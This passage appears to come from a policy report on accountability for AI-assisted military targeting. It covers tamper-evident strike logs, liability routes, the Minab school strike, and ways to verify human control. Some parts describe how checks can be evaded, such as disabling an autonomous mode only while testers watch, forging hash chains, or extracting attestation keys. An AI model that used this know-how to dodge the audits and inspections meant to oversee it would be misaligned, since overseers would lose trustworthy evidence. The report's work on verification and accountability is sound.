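| **Authority** | Commander 5 ordered the strike at 10:49 under mission order 118 | Whether the order covered this road and this kind of target |
| **Outcome** | One missile at 10:53; truck destroyed; nobody checked for civilians | Whether the army looked for harm |
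| **Later change** | 5 May: a patrol reports a family in the truck. Added as record 431; record 412 left as it was | When the army learned of the mistake |

To find out whether version 1.0 would have marked the same truck, someone has to run the video through both versions, so the army must keep a working copy of each. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the army may not have a copy. Wei and Shu warn that a military customer in that position may be unable to reconstruct why a model refused a request or changed an answer. A language model may also answer differently the second time, so the record must include its exact words.

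The score of 0.81 does not mean there was an 81 percent chance that the truck was military. On the road where nine in ten vehicles are civilian, only 57 percent of version 2.0's marks are right on average. The army can learn how likely a mark with a score of 0.81 is to be right only by checking how often earlier marks with similar scores were right, so it must record outcomes as well.

The authority field needs more than a login because, as Blycha and colleagues argue about AI agents, technical permission is not legal authority. An access log would show that commander 5's account could order a strike, while the mission order shows who gave the commander that power and for which targets.

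The army should also record the boxes that operators reject, because otherwise nobody can tell whether operator 22 approves everything. Video is cheap to store. Fifteen minutes at 4 megabits per second takes 450 megabytes, so a clip that long for each of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck with help from Maven and its companion platform would take up about six terabytes in total, which fits on one hard drive.

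### How to make changes visible

After the relatives complain, someone with access to the army's servers could change "3 seconds" to "30 seconds". A *tamper-evident log* makes such a change detectable. It uses a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to create a second file that produces the same string.

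The log works like this:

1. The software closes record 412 and calculates its hash.
2. It copies that hash into record 413 before calculating the hash of 413, then copies the new hash into record 414, and so on. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.
3. Every hour, the software sends the newest hash to a second party outside the army, such as a parliamentary inspector, who stores it with the time it arrived.
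4. An investigator later recalculates the whole chain from the army's records and compares the result with the hash the inspector holds.

With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the chain might look like this:

| Record | Original hash | Hash after someone changes record 412 |
|---|---|---|
| 412 | 7c1e | b905 |
| 413 | 20fa | 5d3c |
| 414, sent to the inspector at 11:00 | e46b | 91a7 |

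A careful forger would recalculate all three hashes so that the army's copy looked consistent. But the chain would then end in 91a7, while the inspector has e46b. The forger would need the inspector's help to hide the change.

The inspector can do this job without seeing any secrets. A hash reveals nothing useful about the target as long as each record includes a long random number, which stops people from guessing likely records and checking them against the hash. Sending hashes on a fixed schedule also avoids revealing when strikes take place. But a hash cannot restore a record that the army deletes, so the second party should also hold an encrypted copy of the full log.

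A matching chain proves that nobody has changed the records since the inspector received the hash, but the records could have been false from the start. If the operator typed "second analyst agreed" when there was no second analyst, the chain would still match. Someone could also alter an entry before the hourly hash goes out, so the software should log each event as it happens and send hashes more often during operations.

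The chain also cannot reveal a strike that nobody logged. To find one, investigators need evidence from another source, such as an inventory showing that a unit has used 12 missiles when its log contains only 11 launches.

### Which rules require records?

IHL requires states to investigate some strikes but doesn't specify what they must record. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected civilians, and to bring them before a court. The ICRC regards a broader duty to investigate suspected war crimes as customary law. At the CCW talks in September 2026, Ukraine likewise said that the duty to have effective ways of investigating violations was customary, and that it was not solely a state's internal affair, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on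 Emerging Technologies* (2026).

These duties generally begin when someone is suspected of breaking the law. If the strike on the family's truck looks like an honest mistake, the army might conclude that it has nothing to investigate. The fact that approval took three seconds could change that conclusion, but only if someone had recorded it.

National rules have a similar gap. A 2020 Pentagon directive on the law of war requires personnel to report incidents when credible information suggests a violation. The directive on autonomous weapons calls for the department's own staff to be able to audit the technology and data behind them. But it doesn't list what to log for each strike, and it probably doesn't cover the vehicle-marking software. An armed service can order fuller records itself, but it can later cancel the order. The incomplete American after-action data that Kwik describes suggest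 that even existing reporting rules do not reliably produce good records.

A contract could be far more specific. The army could require the supplier to build every field in the sample record into the software and to keep each old version for ten years, but the army could still switch the logging off.

The most detailed model comes from civil law. As Morgan notes, the EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems. Suppliers must build it in, and both suppliers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Authorities can demand access to the supplier's logs. After a serious incident, the supplier may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause before informing the authorities. (These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.)

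For systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition cameras, the act lists what a log must contain at a minimum: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The vehicle-marking software does a similar job with much more at stake, but the act excludes military systems. An army could copy the list voluntarily, though six months would be too short a time to keep the logs in a war where relatives may be unable to complain for years.

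The December 2025 CCW draft would require states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, but it would not require them to keep logs. In September, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed filling this gap by adding that states should retain records "such as operational logs" that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. The speaker said traceability was the concept the text covered least.

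Britain suggested to the same meeting that the text drop traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, because it was closely related to explainability. But the difference matters for record-keeping. An engineer may be able to explain why version 2.0 of a system tends to misidentify certain trucks but be unable to establish what it showed operator 22 at 10:42.

Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the requirement that systems be traceable, but the experts removed it. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair also shortened what appears to be the investigation clause and told delegates that it now avoided "dictating or interfering in internal matters". No logging duty appears in accounts of the final report. Utrecht's sentence would have been a modest addition, since it used "should" and left the records with the state.

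### Secrecy and capture

Armies have good reasons to keep strike records secret. From record 412, an enemy could learn how high the drone flew, how sharp its camera was and what score a truck needed before the software marked it. With a few hundred such records, the enemy might work out which trucks the software misses and disguise its own to match. An enemy could recover the log from a drone that crashed in its territory, and hackers would want to break into an archive of every strike. Türkiye's objection to sharing source code and training data is easier to meet, because a strike record doesn't have to include either.

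Encryption reduces the danger from a crash. The drone can encrypt each entry with a public key, while the private key needed to decrypt it stays at headquarters. Whoever captures the drone gets files they cannot read, though they might keep them and break the encryption years later. The drone should also send its entries home during the flight, because a crash could destroy the only copy. Jamming may block these transmissions, so some gaps in the records will not be evidence of wrongdoing.

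With *sealed storage*, the army protects the archive by giving an outside body an encrypted copy of the log and splitting the key, so that neither can open the copy alone. A binding rule must specify when the army has to hand over its half, for instance after a credible report of civilian deaths, because otherwise the army could refuse.

Someone trustworthy still has to read the records. Participants in Afina's exercise suggested vetted auditors, and the EU AI Act offers a precedent. When police forces develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only regulators' staff with the right security clearance may see it. Defence inspectors with the right clearance could likewise read the records on site.

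The inspector would not need to read all 13,000 records. If one in 20 were incomplete or contradicted its own video, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector should choose the sample after receiving the hashes, so that the army cannot alter the selected records first.

The public has to take cleared inspectors' word for much of what they find. Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic were in this position. A rule could at least entitle inspectors to publish how many records they requested, how many were missing and how many failed the hash check, since none of these figures would help an enemy evade detection.

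A law might release camera heights and thresholds after ten years, since they lose much of their value once the army retires a system. However, a successor trained on the same footage could share the old system's weaknesses. The family should not have to wait ten years to learn who destroyed the truck. Within weeks, an inspector could confirm to them that the army had recorded the strike and classed the truck as military, without releasing any of the video.

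## Who answers for unlawful harm?

Once an inspector has confirmed that the army destroyed the family's truck, the family will want to know who is legally responsible. The law offers four ways to establish responsibility, and each requires different proof.

| Route | What someone must prove | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| **State responsibility** | The conduct was the state's and broke an international duty | The governments, by negotiation, or a court that both accept |
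| **Individual crime** | A prohibited act, and the required intent or knowledge | A criminal court, most often in the suspect's own country |
| **Command responsibility** | A subordinate's crime, which a commander with effective control knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | The same courts |
| **Supplier liability** | A defect or carelessness that caused the harm, with no valid defence | A civil court |

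### Claims against the state

A state answers for what its armed forces do in war. The operator and the commander act for the state, and the software is equipment they use, so the relatives don't have to find a guilty soldier. They do have to show that the strike broke a rule, which is harder. Lawyers disagree about whether an army violates the rule of distinction when it reasonably mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. The duty of precaution is more promising. Record 412 shows that the operator looked for three seconds and that the army did not fire for another eleven minutes, so a second look was feasible.

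A state that breaks the law owes reparation, but usually only another state can demand it, and an international court can hear the claim only if both states consent. In July 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

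### Crimes and commanders

A prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew or intended. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker intentionally directs the attack at them. A genuine mistake about the target is therefore a defence. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Galić* (2003) that recklessness could be enough.

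Whether operator 22 was reckless depends on what the operator knew about the software. On a road where nine in ten vehicles are civilian, 43 percent of the vehicles that version 2.0 marks are civilian. If the army struck ten marked vehicles without further checks, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle would be 99.6 percent. The law is unsettled on whether being almost sure that some strike will go wrong counts as knowledge about any particular strike. But if nobody had measured the error rate, or nobody had told the operator, the prosecutor could hardly raise that question, so the operator's ignorance would be a protection.

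Command responsibility does not solve this problem, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and an operator who makes an honest mistake has not committed one. A commander who never asked about error rates may therefore escape liability as well. A commander who personally ordered a strike faces the same test of intent as anyone else.

National military law can cover lesser faults. American law, for instance, punishes dereliction of duty through neglect. But prosecutors might not bring such charges. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US Central Command, which ran the inquiry, found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they did not know they were striking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary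 measures, and none faced criminal charges. Central Command did publish a redacted report within seven months of the attack.

### Suing the supplier

The relatives could sue the maker of the vehicle-marking software, but the maker would probably reply that the operator and commander made the decision. In the United States, suppliers have two further protections.

One is the *government contractor defence*, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court set three conditions under which a supplier escapes liability for such a design, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) restates:

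1. The United States approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about the dangers the specifications entailed.

Precise specifications protect a supplier because it cannot both build what the government ordered and obey a state law that requires a different design. The Court gave the contrasting example of a contract that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not how to build it. The maker could fulfill that contract and also obey a legal duty to add a safety feature, so it could be liable for leaving the feature out. Suppliers generally get no protection when the government buys a stock model either.

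An off-the-shelf language model looks much like a stock product. A requirement that software mark at most 5 in 900 civilian vehicles resembles a specified cooling capacity, since it sets a result and leaves the method to the supplier. A company that trained its model carelessly probably couldn't use that requirement as a defense. But if the supplier warned the army that version 2.0 marks 8 percent of civilian vehicles, and the army approved that version and specified the score at which it marks a vehicle, the supplier could argue that the army had chosen the risk.

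The warning condition gives suppliers a good reason to disclose bad test results, but it also means the relatives could lose their claim because everyone had documented the danger properly. In the United States, they would also find it very hard to sue the army instead.

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but two of its exclusions are obstacles to suing the army. One covers claims arising from combatant activities in wartime, and the other covers claims that arise abroad. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the government and the companies behind Aegis, the *Vincennes*'s air defence system, which they alleged was defectively designed. A federal appeals court rejected all the claims. It treated the undeclared conflict in the Gulf as a time of war and considered it irrelevant whether the crew had chosen its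 target carefully or by mistake. It also barred the claims against the manufacturers, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force in an authorised action. On that reasoning, the relatives would have lost even if they had proved that Aegis was defective.

The 2026 ruling weakens this second protection. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, suffered permanent injuries when a Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision. The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to let Hencely's suit proceed. The majority noted that the combatant-activities exception does not itself cover contractors, and held that federal interests could at most block claims that challenge the military's own conduct or decisions.

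The case concerned services, so it does not settle what happens when a weapon or its software is defective. *Koohi* probably still protects a supplier from a claim that is in substance about the choice of target, but it offers less protection for a hidden fault that the military neither ordered nor knew about. Justice Alito warned in dissent that such trials could expose sensitive documents and put commanders on the witness stand. This is a serious problem for targeting software, because most of the relevant evidence is likely to be classified. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that defence contractors will reconsider their risks and prices. Their insurers might also start asking for error rates.

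### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with sufficiently autonomous weapons, nobody can fairly answer for a wrongful death. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for each wrongful death.
2. People cannot fairly bear responsibility for actions they neither control nor can predict.
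3. The designers of a fully autonomous weapon neither control nor can predict which targets it will choose, and they may have warned the army about this.
4. The commander who sends it out is in the same position.
5. The weapon cannot bear responsibility because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. Therefore nobody can bear responsibility, and using such weapons is wrong.

One reply is that the designers and the commander can predict enough to be held responsible. Blycha and colleagues point out that under negligence law, harm is foreseeable if someone could have foreseen its general kind, even when nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. A commander who releases a drone with a known error rate can foresee that it will hit civilian vehicles, though not which ones. Sparrow anticipated a version of this reply, which compares such weapons to artillery that sometimes misses,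 but thought the comparison failed once a machine's choices were truly its own. His objection may be right about some future weapon, but it is much less convincing for a classifier whose errors the army can measure.

Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a senior person could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. Australia moves partway towards this by naming accountable officers. Punishing an officer who has consented is less unfair, but consenting doesn't help the officer prevent the harm.

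Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, question whether someone must be to blame for every death. If a bridge collapses in a freak storm, perhaps nobody is to blame if it met a proper safety standard, but if it fell short, investigators can look for the designer, inspector or official who let it open. Similarly, armies could set a tolerable failure rate for a weapon and blame whoever fielded one that exceeded it. This is the best reply for present systems, but it requires a set failure limit and test results, which existing regimes rarely guarantee.

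Others appeal directly to the law. "The person has to be accountable no matter what level of automation is used," the commentator Husain told Fortune (2026). Assaad and Dorsey likewise hold that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets, however autonomous the system. They are right about the duty, but a court can convict someone of breaching it only if it finds the required mental element. Criminal law therefore has a gap even if Sparrow is wrong about morality.

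Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that a state compensate the victims when an autonomous weapon it used causes a serious violation of international humanitarian law, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. The state chooses whether to field the weapon and can best afford to pay for the harm it causes. Liability would also give the state a reason to test the weapon more carefully. Prosecutors could still pursue anyone who committed a crime.

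States would have to agree to pay compensation without fault, and a rich state might simply pay and continue the conduct that caused the harm. The proposal also needs to cover decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons. A human approved the mark on the family's truck, so a rule confined to autonomous weapons would not help the relatives. Compensation without fault would be at least as useful for decision-support software, because an operator's honest mistake can defeat a criminal case just as easily.

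### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war on Iran, an attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, a California television station. The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) reports that Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk missile.

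The site had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen, partly because intelligence systems were not connected. CNN's sources gave a more damaging account, reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that staff, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it.

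The Pentagon has been slow to account for the strike:

- **March:** A preliminary military inquiry found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated target data, according to people who spoke to reporters for WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. President Trump had at first blamed Iran.
- **April:** Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command, KEYT reports.
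- **May:** Central Command's chief said that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).
- **July:** Lawmakers demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) said that leaders had still not ordered the usual intelligence review. An official blamed the delay on failures that went back years.
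- **November:** The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

How far AI contributed is unclear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven for targeting during the campaign, but that does not establish what Maven did with this site. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from old information. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article, relays what officials told Bloomberg: overreliance on AI was one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Its headline claims more than this evidence supports. None of these accounts establishes that an AI system proposed the school as a target.

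Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time. Amodei said in June that Anthropic did not "know exactly how these models were used", but that he thought the principle of a human making the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web rightly objects that he could not know whether the principle was obeyed if he did not know how the models were used. Grok was also involved in the war. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports the government's statement in a lawsuit that the military had used Grok for strikes on Iran.

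### The four routes in Minab

The case against the state is the strongest. If American forces fired the missile, the act is attributable to the United States. The fence, the analyst's note and the alerts suggest that a further check was feasible, so the reported facts support a finding that the United States breached its duty of precaution. Defense Secretary Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, but experts said that being beside or even inside a Guards compound does not make a school a legitimate target, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The main obstacle is finding a court to hear the case. In 2018 the United States announced that it was ending the friendship treaty under which Iran had brought several cases to the International Court of Justice.

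A criminal case needs a defendant who knew that the building was a school or, on a broader reading of the law, recklessly ignored the possibility. Someone who approved the strike after reading a warning about this particular site might meet that standard, but someone who dismissed a routine notice that some data were old probably would not. Human Rights Watch has called for a war crimes investigation, which could establish who saw what. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court, though Iran could accept its jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory.

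A prosecutor could not convict senior officers through command responsibility without first proving that a subordinate committed a crime. The officers' duty to punish subordinates also arises only if there was such a crime, even though the long delay looks bad.

Families suing Palantir or Anthropic would first have to show that the company's software contributed to the strike. The reported alerts may help Palantir, because they suggest that people ignored the platform's warning. If the fault lay in the missing connection between databases, Palantir's defence would depend on its contract. It would have a good defence if the Pentagon had specified which databases to connect, and a weaker one if the Pentagon had asked only for reliable targets. Another obstacle for the families would be *Koohi*, an earlier case about Iranian civilians whom American forces killed by mistake.

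### What each regime would add

The next table applies the main regimes to Minab, along with liability without fault and a binding duty to test and record.

| Regime | Who would have to answer | What evidence it would guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing law of war** | The United States, for a breach; individuals only if they had the required intent or knowledge | No test results or strike records |
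| **The Pentagon's own rules** | Its staff, through discipline | An internal inquiry that it may keep secret |
| **Supplier's internal review** | Nobody outside the company | General tests of the product, none of this target |
| **Contract** | The supplier, but only to the Pentagon | Whatever the Pentagon bought the right to see |
| **CCW text of September 2026** | Nobody new, if humans selected the target | None for this strike |
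| **Liability without fault, extended to decision support** | The United States, for compensation | None, though it would have more reason to test |
| **Binding duty to test and record** | Nobody new, but all four routes become easier to prove or rule out | Test results, and a record of each approval |

Investigators can establish some facts without any such duty. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, human rights reports and interviews, and satellite images show how the site changed. But other facts will be available only if someone measured or logged them at the time:

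- **How outdated the target list was.** Before the war, the Pentagon could have checked a random sample of entries against recent images. Finding no outdated entry among 299 would have supported a rate below 1 percent, which could still mean up to about ten wrong sites among 1,000 targets.
- **What the software did.** It might have proposed the site, ranked it or merely displayed it. Investigators would also need to know which model and version it used.
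- **What the warnings said.** A prosecutor would need to know who saw an alert about this site and who dismissed it.
- **How long anyone looked.** Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators get very little time to review targets, but that does not establish how long they spent on this one.
- **What commanders already knew.** Earlier test results might show that they had good reason to expect such mistakes.

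Tests have to measure the kind of failure that caused the harm. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. Those figures would matter a great deal if Maven had misidentified the type of building in an image, but they explain little about Minab if, as reported, the building was already on file as a naval facility and nobody checked whether it still was.

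## Can outsiders verify a claim of human control?

The statement "a human is in control" combines several claims, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others. An army that destroys the wrong truck will usually point out that a human approved the strike. For record 412 that would be true, since operator 22 approved box 7. But the family would learn very little from it, because the operator spent three seconds on a screen with 15 boxes.

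### Four claims in one

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Strike in record 412 |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approved this attack** | A command signed with the operator's own key, timed before the launch | True |
| **That person had the time and information to judge it** | A recording of the screen, the time taken, and how often the operator catches wrong marks | Doubtful |
| **Someone could have stopped it** | A working abort command, and a log showing that it could reach the weapon | Probably true, as the missile came eleven minutes later |
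| **The system could not have attacked without approval** | Wiring and control software that give it no way to fire | True, as the software only marks vehicles |

The army could fairly claim control on three of the four counts, but the strike went wrong on the fourth, which is a good reason not to add the counts together. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) gives human control a weighted score based on how well a state understands a system, how well it can predict, override and later audit it, and how much time it has to intervene. In such a score, excellent audit logs could offset an operator's lack of time to intervene. The paper acknowledges that it found no published weights for these five dimensions.

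Wei and Shu also consider "human in the loop" an insufficient description. They want people to be able to reject a model's output without disrupting their work, see which version and data produced it, and escalate difficult cases. They also want no output to trigger force directly. An inspector could test all of this at a console, but would not learn how operators behave during a long night shift.

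Even the word "approved" needs a definition. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for a group of scholars who want to ban autonomous weapons, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) ask whether an operator has to move a cursor onto the target, or can just say "Go" if the system shows only one group. They suggest requiring one deliberate act to select an ambiguous target and another to fire. They would also require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. That would be hard for any army that works through thousands of machine-generated proposals.

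### Why inspecting hardware is not enough

Arms inspectors have often relied on physical differences between weapons. A US–Soviet treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told the two missiles apart by their neutron emissions, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. The paper finds no comparable instrument for AI.

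An inspector who examined only a drone's airframe would miss a software change that made it autonomous. A remotely controlled drone may already carry the cameras, computer and weapon that an autonomous one needs. Gubrud and Altmann warned that making it autonomous could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a loitering munition, which circles an area before diving onto a target, may change between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. Militaries also want software that is easy to replace. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) reports that in February the US Air Force publicly validated a reference architecture for autonomy, a common design meant to let different companies' software run on the same aircraft.

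Hardware inspection becomes more useful if designers build the human step into the hardware. A drone's firing circuit could stay disconnected until it received a code from a physical key held by the operator. An inspector could check that circuit without reading the drone's targeting software. But the army could rewire it after the visit, or the operator could leave the key in the console all the time. The drone also couldn't fire if jamming blocked the code, so many commanders would object to the design.

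### Reading the code and watching trials

In a design inspection, outsiders read the control software and look for any route from the sensors to the trigger that bypasses the operator. Gubrud and Altmann call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and they expect states to find the attempt far too intrusive. "Virtually impossible" is probably too strong for a small firing controller, because engineers can prove some properties of short programs mathematically. The claim is more convincing for a drone's complete software. Any proof also covers only the version that the inspectors saw.

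Buyers may be able to verify more than treaty inspectors because they can refuse to pay. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) describes a policy brief by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah on AI-enabled weapons in Africa, where buyers often cannot check suppliers' claims about their targeting software. By one count, the African Union and 19 African countries acquired 167 drone systems with autonomous features between 2000 and 2024. Gor and Yeboah want suppliers to declare autonomous functions and targeting limits. Regional assessors would examine sensitive systems under controlled access at delivery and after updates, and buyers could suspend a contract if a claim failed.

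Assessors could also watch trials. They might present a drone with targets while the operator withholds approval, order aborts at moments the army did not choose, and then cut the radio link. As with marking errors, 299 independent trials without an unapproved attack would support a rate of such attacks below 1 percent in those conditions.

That result would be good evidence against a malfunction but poor evidence against cheating, because the army could disable an autonomous mode for the day. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Assessors can make this harder by testing a randomly chosen drone from a working unit without warning, but they still cannot rule out a mode that needs a secret command.

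### Sealed records of each attack

Since Gubrud and Altmann doubted that anyone could prove the absence of an autonomous option, they proposed checking attacks after the event:

1. The console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands.
2. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are public, calculates a hash of the record and stamps it with the time. The state keeps the record itself.
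3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to collect the hashes and check both boxes.
5. If there is enough evidence to suspect that an attack was autonomous, the organisation asks the state to produce that record and compares it with the hash.

Together, the two boxes would show that a command came before the shot and that the weapon was in contact with that console. Even if the organisation challenged an attack, the state could reveal only selected details.

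The method has several weaknesses. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove who gave a command, because an operator could lend someone the key. A drone that the state never registered would have no box. A state might refuse to open a record, which would be suspicious but would not prove a violation. The method also sets no standard for judging a record's contents. The video for record 412 would confirm that operator 22 approved box 7 after three seconds, but the organisation would still need a rule on whether three seconds was enough.

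Wei and Shu's 2026 design records much of the same information, but the state alone controls the logs. Outsiders could rely on them only if something like the glass box were added.

### Proving which software is running

*Attestation* is meant to detect changes made to software after an inspection. A security chip calculates a hash of the program as the computer starts. When a verifier sends a random number, the chip signs both the number and the hash, using a key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The verifier compares the hash with that of the approved version, and the random number shows that the army isn't replaying an old answer.

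Attestation could have revealed that the army was running version 2.0 of the vehicle-marking software when its legal review covered only 1.0. The hash must also cover the settings, because someone could leave the program unchanged but lower the score at which it marks a vehicle.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe or that anyone supervises it. The army also has the chip, so its engineers have time to try to extract the key. They could even leave the approved computer running and connect the weapon to another computer, so inspectors would have to check the wiring too.

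A cryptographic proof can show mathematically that a particular output came from a particular model, so inspectors don't have to trust the chip. Such proofs are slow to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 method that needed 803 seconds to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. An officer could not wait that long before each strike, but an inspector could later request proofs for a sample of runs. At that speed, proofs for 59 runs would take about 13 hours on one processor.

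### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

None of these methods can show that an operator exercised judgement. Experiments can measure *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

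Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

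The main comparison used the easier aircraft, on which participants could check the AI's advice for themselves:

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which participants switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Trials in which participants rejected the AI's correct advice | 44.4 percent | 45.1 percent |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |

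The last row gives higher figures than the first because it leaves out trials in which the AI was right. It also adjusts for differences between the groups, such as their practice scores. This adjustment matters because people who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the public averaged only 52 percent in practice, barely better than chance, compared with 77 percent for the cadets.

The experiment's results for trained officers are encouraging, but they probably understate the risk in the vehicle-marking system. Participants formed an opinion before seeing the advice, whereas operator 22 sees a box labelled "military truck" from the start. No participant had worked a long shift or could kill someone by making a mistake. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

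Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the experimenters described the source of the advice as well tested (8.5 against 4.6 percent), and whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. Relying more on a well-tested source is sensible if the label is accurate, but a supplier's flattering test result could also make operators less careful. Real improvements in reliability carry a risk too, because a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

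An army could test its operators directly with recorded video that deliberately includes civilian vehicles the software has wrongly marked. If an operator rejected all 59 wrong marks in a trial, the result would support an approval rate below 5 percent for such marks. The trial must also include correct marks, because otherwise an operator who rejected every mark would pass. Participants often rejected good advice, so frequent rejection is not evidence of good judgement.

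### What is known about Lavender

The best-known dispute about human control concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that marks suspected militants in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the army relied almost completely on the system in the first weeks, when Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source described people as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The army allegedly knew that about 10 percent of the marks were errors.

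At 20 seconds each, one analyst could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and checking that a person was male would have caught very few of those errors. More time would have helped only if the analyst had also looked at the intelligence.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied this, telling the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected harm to civilians. The reply describes what analysts were supposed to do but gives no approval times or rejection rates. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology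 to produce targets on a large scale.

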